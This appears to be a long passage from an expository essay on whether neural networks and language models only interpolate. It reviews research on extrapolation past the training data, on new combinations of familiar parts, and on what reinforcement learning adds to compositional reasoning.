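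The network's answers to odd numbers make sense given the binary coding, and Marcus calls its response "a perfectly reasonable induction". The adults he asked informally made a different induction and copied the final 1. Freeborn describes the network's answers as nonsensical, but his summary leaves out the coding.

Marcus defined the "training space" as all inputs whose feature values each appeared somewhere in the training data, and said that it depends on both the examples and how they are represented. If a network was trained on 101 and 011, then 111 is in the training space, because each of its digits has appeared in that position before. This test is looser than the convex hull, because each coordinate only has to match a value seen in training, regardless of the others.

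The verdicts differ sharply. Suppose a network with four binary digits trains on every even number from 0 to 14 except 6, and then has to return 6 (0110) and 7 (0111):

| Test | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Between training numbers on the number line | Inside | Inside |
| Each binary digit has a familiar value | Inside | Outside |
| Convex hull of the binary digits | Outside | Outside |

Only the middle row separates the even number from the odd one, and it also matches how such networks behave. Marcus chose that row's coordinates based on his explanation of why training fails on a digit that never varies.

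A different coding removes the failure. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, considers a network with a single input unit, whose activity is the number itself, joined to a single output unit. Such a network can only compute functions of the form mx + b. The examples 2 → 2 and 4 → 4 fix m at 1 and b at 0, so the network returns 7 for 7. It also returns 1,000,001 for 1,000,001, which is extrapolation by any standard on the number line. But the same restriction means it could never learn, for example, to turn a person's place in the phone book into their telephone number. Its success on odd numbers comes from its inductive bias, the preference among functions that it brings to the data, and has little to do with whether those numbers lie "inside" the range of the training examples.

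One can get the same effect while keeping the binary digits. Marcus observes that nothing makes his network treat all the columns alike. A designer can force it to by using one set of connections for every digit. Each even number then supplies several examples of a one-digit task, and together these examples include both 0 → 0 and 1 → 1. The network will copy a final 1 correctly although no training example had a 1 in that position. Sharing the connections changes both the network's inductive bias and its effective coordinates. The odd numbers are still outside the data when the coordinates are each digit's value and place, but they are inside it when the only coordinate is the digit's value.

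Marcus also shows that the boundary depends on the task. He took a network that handled four-digit patterns and added a unit that switched it between copying its input and inverting it (swapping 1s and 0s). He trained it to invert all 16 patterns, so the last digit took both values many times, but to copy only those ending in 0. It still failed to copy 1111. Its experience with the last digit in inverting did not carry over to copying. Anyone who claims that an input is inside the training data therefore has to specify the task, and long exposure to a word or symbol is weaker evidence than it appears.

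Marcus replies in his 1998 paper that any finite coding will leave some features outside the training space. He is right, but which features are left out depends heavily on the coding, and he allows that researchers might find one that brings every readable word inside. Something like this has since happened for new words. His simulations gave each word its own unit, so a made-up word such as "blicket" used an untrained unit, and the network could not complete "a blicket is a ...". Today's language models split unfamiliar words into pieces that appeared in their training data. They can still fail on a made-up word, but no longer for the reason Marcus gave.

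### Fixing the space before the result

Whether an input counts as interpolation or extrapolation can change with the coordinates. The claim that models only interpolate is therefore testable only if someone specifies the task, the coordinates, the measure of nearness and a rule for which inputs should fail before the result is known.

One version of Chollet's position can be tested. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, networks handle only those factors of variation that the training data cover extensively, such as camera angle or lighting in pictures of pets. If a factor stays constant during training, the network should therefore fail when that factor varies. Marcus's last digit was such a factor, and his network failed as predicted. A network that shared its connections across digits would not have failed, so the rule must specify which kinds of network it covers. The rule is also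 hard to test on large language models, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to see which factors stayed constant.

A learned space can also work if the steps are done in the right order. Bonnasse-Gahot fitted his autoencoder to the training images alone. A researcher could do the same, choose the number of dimensions by a stated rule, and list the new images that are far from every training example before looking at the classifier's answers. His results suggest that the list would predict errors fairly well for networks like his. Such a prediction would be useful, but it wouldn't show a general limit, because distance in his experiments made errors more likely without making them certain.

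Freeborn's conclusion that both camps are probably right holds up well for ordinary predictions on familiar kinds of data. He adds, without measuring it, that networks are likely to extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold, because the regularities they learn often fail to extend far past the training data. "Beyond the manifold" could mean two things. If the training views of the chair run from 0° to 90°, the view from 180° is on the same curve but past the end of the data. A double exposure of two training views is off the curve but inside the convex hull. A network might handle one and fail on the other. For views past the end of the data, the outcome depends on whether the network has learned a rule that still holds there.

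## Curve fitting and prediction beyond the range of the data

The exact-fit sense of "interpolation" comes from numerical analysis, where an interpolating curve passes through every given point. Machine-learning researchers likewise say that a model with zero training error is in the "interpolation regime". Large networks often fit their training data exactly, or almost exactly, because they have so many adjustable parameters.

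A lookup table fits its training data exactly, and a large network that generalises well may do so too. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that when a network can fit its data this well, many different settings of its parameters reach the lowest possible training error, so the training error can't show which settings will do well on new inputs.

Chollet's phrase for an LLM, "a big curve fit", describes the training procedure. A limit on what the model can do would have to come from the kind of curve that procedure produces, and different procedures produce very different curves through the same points.

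### Four points and a question about x = 10

Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the outputs are their squares, 0, 1, 4 and 9. Three ways of fitting a curve to these data have zero training error but give different outputs at x = 10. Copying the output of the nearest training example gives 9. Joining the points with straight lines and continuing the last one gives 44, because that line rises by 5 for each step of x and there are seven steps from 3 to 10. Fitting a quadratic gives 100.

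The first method can't predict anything above 9 here, because its predictions are weighted averages of the training outputs with no negative weights. A million more examples between 0 and 3 would not change that. This limit comes from averaging, and the other two methods don't have it. The straight-line method can predict arbitrarily large values, and although it gets squares wrong, it would correctly predict a quantity that grows at a constant rate.

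The four points don't determine which method is right. The expression x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is zero at all four of them and 5,040 at x = 10. Adding it to x² gives another curve that fits the data exactly but equals 5,140 at x = 10. Adding a suitable multiple of the expression instead can give any value there. Choosing between these curves requires an inductive bias.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, ran a more realistic version of this test. They turned 100 school word problems into short programs, of the kind that works out a price after discount and tax, and ran each program on many different inputs. Each method saw 102 rows of inputs and answers and had to predict the answers for 26 more. In the hard version, the test rows were those with the largest answers. About 96% of these answers were above every training answer, although 82% of the test rows kept each main input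 within its training range. The same row can therefore be inside the range of the data by its inputs and outside it by its output. These are the percentages of answers that each method got right to the nearest whole number:

| Method | Test rows chosen at random | Test rows with the largest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (averages training answers) | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| TabPFN v2.5 (a network trained in advance on artificial tables) | 39.5 | 7.8 |
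| Fitted quadratic formula | 42.0 | 38.0 |
| PySR (searches for a formula that fits) | 81.9 | 76.1 |

TabPFN followed the upward trend beyond the training answers, so it was not capped as the random forest was, but it rarly hit the exact number. Giving it sixteen times as many rows raised its score on the largest answers by only 0.4 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias rather than missing information, since PySR found every test answer in 72 of the 100 problems from the same rows. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the formula methods used only the main inputs while the others also got derived columns such as logarithms and remainders. Still, it seems unlikely that TabPFN lacked information.

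### What neural networks do past the data

A neural network's behaviour at x = 10 has to be worked out or measured, because the network has no built-in formula for squares or rule about averaging. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did both in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. They proved that the output of such a network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the data in any direction v from the origin. At the point tv, the change in output over a further step of length h approaches β·h as t grows, where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data but not on t. The error in the slope shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t.

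The proof assumes a two-layer network with infinitely many units and random starting values, trained in infinitely small steps to minimize squared error. No real network meets all of these conditions. But in experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions straightened almost immediately outside the training range, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of their variation. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. In the example, such a network would predict a value closer to 44 than to 100 at x = 10.

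ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions correctly if the training data cover every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, the networks extrapolated incorrectly, much as Marcus's networks did when the last digit was always 0 in training.

Designers can also get past the straight-line limit by building the right operation into the network. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town is the minimum, over all neighbouring towns, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the road from there. If the designer builds in "take the minimum", the trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. Networks with this design predicted well on maps with sizes, layouts and road lengths unlike those in training. Networks that added up the neighbours' values instead did not, because their trained parts had to approximate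 the minimum, and the approximation failed outside the training range. In a similar test with objects moving under gravity, supplying the gravitational term as an input improved predictions for new masses and distances, although the network could in principle have computed that term from its existing inputs.

A two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolates quadratics well, but a four-layer version fails because repeated squaring produces higher powers. A sceptic can fairly object that in these cases someone who already knew the form of the answer built it into the network. Xu and colleagues concede that building in the right form usually takes expert knowledge or a long search over designs.

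The straight-line result doesn't carry over directly to the networks behind today's language models, because those networks contain normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers in a layer to a standard spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such step bounds the network's average output, however far the input is from the training data. Their main theorem also assumes infinite width, but when they trained small networks on a quadratic, those without normalisation continued in a straight line and those with it soon levelled off. The bound depends on the training data and need not equal the largest training output, so it is looser than the one on averages. The guarantee also depends on how training picks the parameters, since Ziomek and colleagues show that other parameter settings could fit the same data just as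 well without it.

Inputs can also be unlike the training data without being large. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks that take high-dimensional inputs, such as photographs and product reviews, on blurred images, sketches and reviews by new users. Across eight datasets, as the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to move towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each category in the training data. For a network trained to minimise squared error, it is the average training output, which would be 3.5 in the example of the four squares.

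Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's layers, which training tunes to the few directions in which familiar inputs vary. An unfamiliar input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, leaving mostly the constants that each layer adds regardless of input. But images designed to fool a classifier pushed its output away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network trained to estimate age. That network gave higher ages for noisier pictures, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles.

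Outside the training data, the outputs of Xu's networks follow a straight line and those of Kang's level off toward a constant. These findings are compatible because the studies changed the input in different ways. Xu and colleagues let its size grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of input and kept its size within ordinary bounds. In both cases the behaviour past the data is fairly predictable, which counts against Howard's wild curve. The outputs are often still wrong, but a predictable error can be useful. For example, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Its best constant guess was to decline, and it declined more often as the images got stranger, without any training on strange images.

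### Learning a function from examples in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) tested this on small versions of the transformer, the type of network that language models use. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs of a randomly chosen linear function of 20 variables. After 40 examples of a new function, the transformer's error was 0.0006, close to that of least squares, the standard method for fitting such functions. Many people concluded that transformers had learned something like a general fitting procedure.

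In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) tested that conclusion by training small transformers on polynomials of degree one to six, with coefficients between −1 and 1, and then testing them on polynomials with larger coefficients. For straight lines, the average squared error was 0.000009 within the training range, 0.04 with coefficients up to 2 and 27 with coefficients up to 10. Least squares stayed exact throughout because the examples in the prompt fully determine the polynomial, so a transformer running least squares would have stayed exact too.

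Earlier work had found that such models keep their outputs between fixed limits, and *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) conjectured that these limits were the largest and smallest values met in training. Naim and colleagues explain the limits by the normalisation step just before the output. A model that computes a single number from a normalised layer has bounded output, so it cannot match any non-constant polynomial over an unlimited range of inputs. Retraining without that step removed the limits, but the error was just as large. A second cause may be that the model's first layer used fewer of the examples in the prompt as the inputs moved out of range, eventually the equivalent of about two. Forcing the layer to spread its attention more widely did not fix the problem either.

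This result does not establish a limit on chatbots. The models were small, each was trained from scratch on one kind of polynomial, and each gave its answer as a single quantity. An LLM writes a number digit by digit, so a limit on the score it assigns to each possible digit does not limit the size of the number it can write. The proof therefore does not rule out an answer of 100 or a million. The failures also do not show that every trained model would fail. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) reports that ordinary models failed to continue the curvature of quadratics and cubics whose parameters were out of range, while a method that starts from a known task and learns how to transform it closed much of the gap.

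There is less evidence on large models, but it is more encouraging. Cheng and colleagues also gave their tables to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as examples in a prompt. It got 39.2% of the largest answers right, compared with 8.9% for TabPFN on the same problems. In most problems it got either every test answer right (32 problems) or none right (49 problems), which suggests that it either found the rule or missed it completely. The prompt also included the column names and a label that identified the public collection the problems came from, which may have helped.

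Words in a prompt can supply an inductive bias. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed several LLMs a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere. Naming the correct family of curves, such as quadratic, improved the predictions from the same points, and naming a wrong family made them worse. They asked for immediate answers without written reasoning, so the results don't show how well a model does when it can work through the problem or run a curve-fitting program. The results do show that an LLM's behaviour past the data depends on what the user tells it as well as on its parameters.

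### Outside the support

In these experiments the researchers chose the training range, so its limits were clear. Real-world data rarely have such clear limits. Xu and colleagues define extrapolation as prediction outside the support, the set of inputs that the process behind the training data had a non-zero chance of producing. An input can be out of distribution and still be inside the support. If 1% of a model's training photographs were taken at night and all of its test photographs were, the test photographs are out of distribution, but all of them may be inside the support.

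For language, people often replace both ideas with the simpler question of whether the text was in the training data. This test is too weak, because nearly every long prompt is new in this sense, even a dull one. If ten different words could sensibly come next at each point in a passage, there would be 10²⁰ sensible passages of twenty words. A training corpus of a hundred trillion words contains at most 10¹⁴ of them, or one in a million. Success on an unseen text is therefore no sign of unusual ability, and the text being unseen isn't enough to explain a failure.

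The support of the true process may have the opposite problem of excluding hardly anything, since people might write almost any string of words with some tiny probability. Nobody can check this, because the true distribution of human writing is unknown. As a practical substitute, Kang and colleagues trained a second, simple model to tell training inputs from test inputs. They scored the test set from 0.5, if this model couldn't tell them apart, to 1, if it always could. They note that a test set containing only one familiar kind of training example would also score high, even though the original model might handle it well.

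Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, offer a formal definition that doesn't depend on the unknown distribution. They take the support to be the sequences that occurred in training, and they measure the distance between texts, for example by the number of words that differ. Two models in a class may agree perfectly on every training sequence but disagree on other texts. The class's "extrapolation uncertainty" at distance δ is the largest such disagreement on any text within δ of the training data. If one model gives "yes" a 90% chance of coming next and the other gives it 20%, they disagree by at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The class is "extrapolable" if its extrapolation uncertainty is zero at every distance.

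The same idea applies to the four squares. Two quadratics that agree at 0, 1, 2 and 3 agree everywhere, so the class of quadratics has no uncertainty at x = 10. If the class includes all polynomials, two that agree at those four points can differ by any amount at x = 10. The definition therefore measures how much the choice of class determines the prediction before any new data arrive.

Extrapolability measures whether models agree, however, and they can agree on a wrong answer. A class containing only a model that always predicts the word "the" is perfectly extrapolable. Cen and colleagues propose inserting synonyms at random places in the text, both in training and in use, but this remedy has the same problem. They prove that the class becomes extrapolable if every unfamiliar prompt produces the same distribution of altered versions as some familiar prompt. The model then has to treat the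 two prompts identically, which is fine if they differ by a synonym but not if they differ by the word "not".

In practice, the random insertions helped somewhat. Cen and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from other web pages and from short stories. They used a standard score, with a maximum of 1, for how closely the continuations resemble human writing. With the insertions, it rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on the web pages but only from 0.11 to 0.13 on the stories. These models are very small by current standards, and the score doesn't measure whether the text is true.

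### What a low test error leaves open

A model's test error is its average error over inputs from a particular process. Inputs that the process never produces don't affect that average, so two models can have the same test error, even with unlimited test data, and give completely different outputs on those inputs.

Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy language whose strings, such as "aabb", follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They trained a transformer on these strings and then gave it openings like "abaa", which break the second rule and so could not occur in training. Such openings can still be completed in a way that obeys the first rule, for example by adding two b's to "abaa". The transformer did this for 43.7% of the impossible openings. Two other transformers, which had extra training on helpful or harmful examples, reached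 the same minimal test error but had very different success rates on these openings. Obeying the first rule on these openings did not lower the test error, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias.

Assuming that every text has some chance of occurring barely helps. If a kind of prompt makes up one in a million test cases, a model that fails on all of them loses only a millionth of its accuracy. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for learning from examples in a prompt. Given a model that can learn this way, they construct another that has almost the same test error but gets the answer wrong.

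Even a network's random starting values can greatly affect how well it predicts beyond the range of its data. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) fitted the same network 1,000 times to noisy points on a rising wave, with x between 20 and 40. The fits were almost equally good in that range, but from 0 to 50 the typical error varied from about 29 to 185, depending only on the random start. They conclude that "interpolation is easy, extrapolation is hard", and warn that reporting only the best run can make a method look far better than it is.

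An assumption about the target function can close this gap where more data from the same region alone may not. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, consider holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their exact values in a small region determine them everywhere else. They take training points from a box in which every input lies between −1 and 1, and bound the error over a larger box. If the function is smooth enough for the size of the larger box, the worst error there shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, apart from the effect of noise. They prove this for polynomials and for specially constructed neural networks. Guarantees that assume much less about the function include a penalty for the distance between training and test data that no amount of training data removes. How far one can safely extrapolate therefore depends on what one may assume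 about the function, not just on whether a point lies outside the data.

People are in the same position. Most people would continue 0, 1, 4, 9 with 16, but the curve that gives 5,140 at x = 10 fits those numbers just as well and continues with 40. The adults whom Marcus asked about binary numbers also went beyond their evidence when they copied the final 1. Physicists did the same with Newton's mechanics. It fitted measurements at everyday speeds for two centuries, but Einstein's would have fitted them just as well, since the two differ noticeably only at very high speeds. Newton's laws were accurate enough to plan the first Moon landing, but they are badly wrong for particles near the speed of light.

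Neither people nor trained models can extrapolate from the data alone, so people do it better only if their inductive biases suit the world better. That may well be true of some tasks, but it has to be shown for each one.

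## New combinations of familiar parts

People often succeed in going beyond their evidence because much of the world consists of reusable parts. Someone who knows the words "purple" and "giraffe" understands "purple giraffe" the first time they hear it. Recombination means putting known parts together in an arrangement absent from the training data. The parts can be words, steps in a calculation or pieces of a program. A fair test of recombination must ensure that the training data included every part but not the arrangement.

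Skills can be combined in far too many ways to learn each combination separately. A hundred skills taken five at a time give 75,287,520 different sets. If order matters, each set has 120 arrangements, for a total of about 9 billion sequences. A training corpus of a hundred trillion words would have room for an example of each at a few hundred words apiece, but people haven't written about every sequence equally often, so it wouldn't include them all. A thousand skills give about 990 trillion sequences, roughly ten for every word in the corpus, so the corpus couldn't hold an example of each. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) draws the natural conclusion that a general system has to learn the simple skills and then learn how to combine them.

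### Whether recombination is interpolation

Howard used "interpolation" in this sense when he dismissed Claude's C compiler. This use is reasonable, since a blend of two known things seems to lie between them, but it has little to do with the convex hull.

The premise that trained models only interpolate is much easier to accept if "interpolate" means "recombine", and it is hard to deny if the parts are small enough. Every English text is an arrangement of letters and punctuation marks, every program runs as a combination of a few kinds of machine instruction, and every proof that Lean accepts is a chain of steps from a short list of rules.

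But the other premise, that a system which only interpolates cannot do X, then becomes very hard to defend. A compiler, a novel or a checkable proof of a new theorem is itself an arrangement of known parts, so being limited to such arrangements doesn't rule out producing one. A sceptic can avoid this by defining the parts as larger units, such as whole proof techniques or software designs, and some discoveries plausibly do need a technique nobody has used before. But the sceptic then needs new evidence for the first premise, showing that models never produce a new technique.

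Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues call much the same ability extrapolation and still conclude that LLMs are limited. They borrow a scale from educational research and place LLMs at "understand" but below "apply". A student who can explain what a verb is and pick out familiar verbs has reached "understand", while a linguist who can work out the parts of speech in an unknown language has reached "apply". They argue that nobody can credit a model with "apply" until a test rules out both memory and help from examples in the prompt. This is a fair requirement for a well-designed experiment, but it would be the same whether they called the ability interpolation or extrapolation.

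### A verb that appeared only on its own

The best-known early experiment is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A network had to translate short commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK and "run left" became LTURN RUN. When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the 20,910 possible commands, the best ones correctly translated more than 99% of the rest, all of which were new arrangements of familiar words.

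Lake and Baroni then removed every combination that contained "jump" from the training data. The networks still trained many times on "jump" by itself, and on the other verbs in all their combinations. A person who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice". The best network got about 1% of the "jump" combinations right.

On the same test with "turn left", the best network scored about 90%, probably because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "run left" and "walk left". The networks had therefore been trained to produce LTURN in many settings, but JUMP only on its own. How well a network can recombine a familiar part thus depends partly on how many different arrangements it has seen that part in. Variety also mattered in Marcus's experiment, where the last binary digit never varied during training.

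Later researchers largely solved SCAN, which showed that the original failure was specific to the networks tested and how they were trained. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a large language model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into simpler ones and solve those in turn. The model then got at least 99% right on every version of the test, including one with commands longer than the examples, where ordinary step-by-step examples had given only 16%. SCAN had been public for years, so the model's training data may have included some of it, but this can't easily explain the gap between two prompts given to the same model. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a stream of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so it had to work out each word's meaning from a few examples and then combine it with others. That network handled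 the "jump" combinations almost without error, although it still failed on longer outputs.

### Two operations and four pairs

Sceptics often cite a more recent experiment on "chain of thought", the written working that a language model produces before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

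The puzzles used two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer. When tested on pairs of operations it had trained on, a model got both strings right 100% of the time. When it had trained on three of the four possible pairs and was tested on the fourth, it got both right 0.01% of the time.

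When the missing pair was "move the first letter to the end, twice", the models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time and then gave the wrong answer. In their training data, that first step was always followed by the alphabet shift. Zhao and colleagues think the models continued as they would have for the most similar pair in that data. In another test, the models were trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in the other. They always wrote the wrong intermediate string but reached the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). So the written working did not describe a general method that the models were following.

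Zhao and colleagues also changed the length and format of the puzzles. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce four. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question also hurt performance, especially when the changes were in the string or the names of the operations. The researchers conclude that apparent reasoning can be a mirage that arises from "memorized or interpolated patterns in the training data".

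Model size alone probably doesn't explain the failure, although people often object that results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models they trained from scratch, which ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, but they found similar trends when they took two ready-made models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and trained them further on the puzzles.

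Lack of variety is a better explanation. Two operations make only four pairs, and a model trained on three of them can fit the training data just as well by treating each pair as a single unit as by learning two separate steps. Zhao and colleagues' follow-up fits this explanation, since a model quickly learned the missing pair when that pair made up about 0.015% of the further training data. The experiment shows convincingly that a fluent chain of thought doesn't prove a model has learned a general method, but it doesn't show how a model trained on thousands of different combinations would perform.

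They also prove a theorem, but it doesn't help establish a limit. Under the theorem, the average error on the test puzzles is at most the training error, plus 2B times the distance between the training and test distributions, plus a term that shrinks as the training data grow, where B is the largest possible error on one puzzle. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 whenever the test contains only combinations absent from training. The bound is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so every model satisfies it, including one that recombines the parts perfectly.

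### Rewarding a model for combining

The models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment learned by imitating worked examples. In reinforcement learning, a model instead tries each problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what they did. One function collapses runs of the same character, and another puts « » around every character. Their order matters: applying both to "aab" gives «a»«b» if the collapsing comes first and «a»«a»«b» if it comes second. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, first learned all 25 functions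 singly. Yuan and colleagues then hid the definitions, rewarded the model for correct answers on combinations from only one group of functions, and tested it on combinations from another.

When rewarded only on problems with a single function, the model reached about 90% accuracy on those but stayed below 25% on pairs of nested functions and close to zero on anything deeper. When rewarded on pairs, it reached 64% on new pairs. Its accuracy also rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although it had never trained on more than two.

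Yuan and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, which worked much worse than rewarding it. The imitation-trained model got 15% of new pairs right and never more than 2.6% of the triples. More than half of its errors on triples came from ignoring the nesting. The model rewarded for pairs never made that mistake, and most of its errors came from applying one of the functions wrongly.

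Learning to combine string functions also helped with an unrelated task, the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic steps solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After further training that rewarded combining string functions, with no reward for Countdown, it solved 35%. A model with the string training but without the basic Countdown steps failed completely. Combining therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, but it helps only if the model knows the steps to be combined.

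A few months earlier, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had reported a less encouraging result in mathematics. The paper separates three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to a harder problem of the same type, such as counting rectangles in a figure with twelve sides instead of eight. Compositional generalisation combines two methods that the model learned separately. Transformative generalisation requires replacing the familiar method with a different one.

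The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about a thousand problems at a time. Gains on the exploratory tests, which used harder versions of the training problems, were often large. On one kind of logic puzzle, the score rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points on harder versions. On geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. In the compositional tests, the model often became good at both separate skills, but in most cases its score on problems that needed them together barely changed. Scores on the transformative tests, which needed a new approach, mostly stayed near zero, and on the one about finding the rank of a matrix, training lowered the score from 70% to 40%.

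Yuan and colleagues suggest that the compositional failure occurred because Sun and colleagues never rewarded the model for combining anything. In Yuan and colleagues' own experiment, rewarding a model for single functions also produced almost no ability to combine them.

For *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues also deliberately chose problems that cannot be solved by applying the two skills one after the other. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial (the values of x that make it zero). The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. Someone who found the real roots of both polynomials (1 for the first, 2 and −2 for the second) would see nothing in common and might conclude that the answer was 1. The problem requires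 algebra that neither practice task does, so it is debatable whether the model had met every part. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested the same three kinds of generalisation on programming tasks and found that training transferred well to problems that combined skills, perhaps because merging two pieces of code requires no new idea. Scores for transformative generalisation again stayed near zero.

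He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested the explanation about reward directly, using three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their tasks involved updating data structures, which programs use to organise information. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of each model on single-step tasks and another on combined tasks, for the same number of training steps.

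The copies trained on single steps improved at single steps but little or not at all on combined tasks. The copies trained on combined tasks improved at both. In a small trial on requests that need one or several calls to outside software tools, He and colleagues found the same pattern. Their results support Yuan and colleagues' explanation. Neither these results nor the early-2025 scores indicate how a present-day model would do on Sun and colleagues' mathematics problems.

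### Variety, incentive and depth

He and colleagues also explain mathematically why practice on single steps can fail to transfer. They prove that if a model's error rate on single steps in its training mix is ε, its chance of failing a combined task is at most C × ε. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often a situation arises per combined task to its share of the training steps. For a task of ten steps, C is at least 10, so even with an ideal training mix, a 1% error rate guarantees only that the model fails no more than 10% of the time. If every combined task includes one situation that makes up only a thousandth of the training steps, C is at least 1,000. A 1% error rate then guarantees nothing, because failures on something so rare would barely raise ε.

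This is a worst case, and a model may do better, but it helps explain why the variety of training combinations matters so much. For both "jump" in SCAN and the missing pair in Zhao and colleagues' puzzles, training never put a part in the setting where the test needed it. He and colleagues found that models trained on single insertions and deletions did about as badly as untrained ones when a task alternated between the two. They also report that other researchers, mostly using small artificial tasks, have found that more data and larger models can produce correct answers on new combinations if the training combinations are varied enough, but that variety alone isn't always sufficient.

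A model also needs an incentive to combine familiar parts, and the incentive seems to work best when it includes failures. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch on the rules of an artificial grammar, where each rule replaces a short string with a single letter. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing long strings to the right letter within a limited space. The hardest problems could not be solved in that space by applying one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts by merging several rules into one valid shortcut and reusing it. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model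 can turn "bae" straight into "a".

Training the model on its own successes also produced many shortcuts, but many of them were invalid. A solution can reach the right letter despite a bad step, and a model trained to imitate that solution learns the bad step along with the good ones. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear mostly in failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues report the same main result for a ready-made model with 4 billion parameters, trained to simplify logic circuits. Its shortcuts included a type that the training had never required.

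Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, seem to disagree, since they saw no new ways of reasoning emerge from reinforcement learning. They taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Each method suits different puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the model that knew both methods learned when to use each and got at least 95% right. Models that knew only one method never found the other, and levelled off at around 50 to 60%.

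The two findings are compatible. In one study, reinforcement learning produced shortcuts in the grammar by combining rules the model already had. In the other, it failed to teach the model to work backwards, which is not a combination of forward steps. Both studies used small models and narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about what the largest models can invent.

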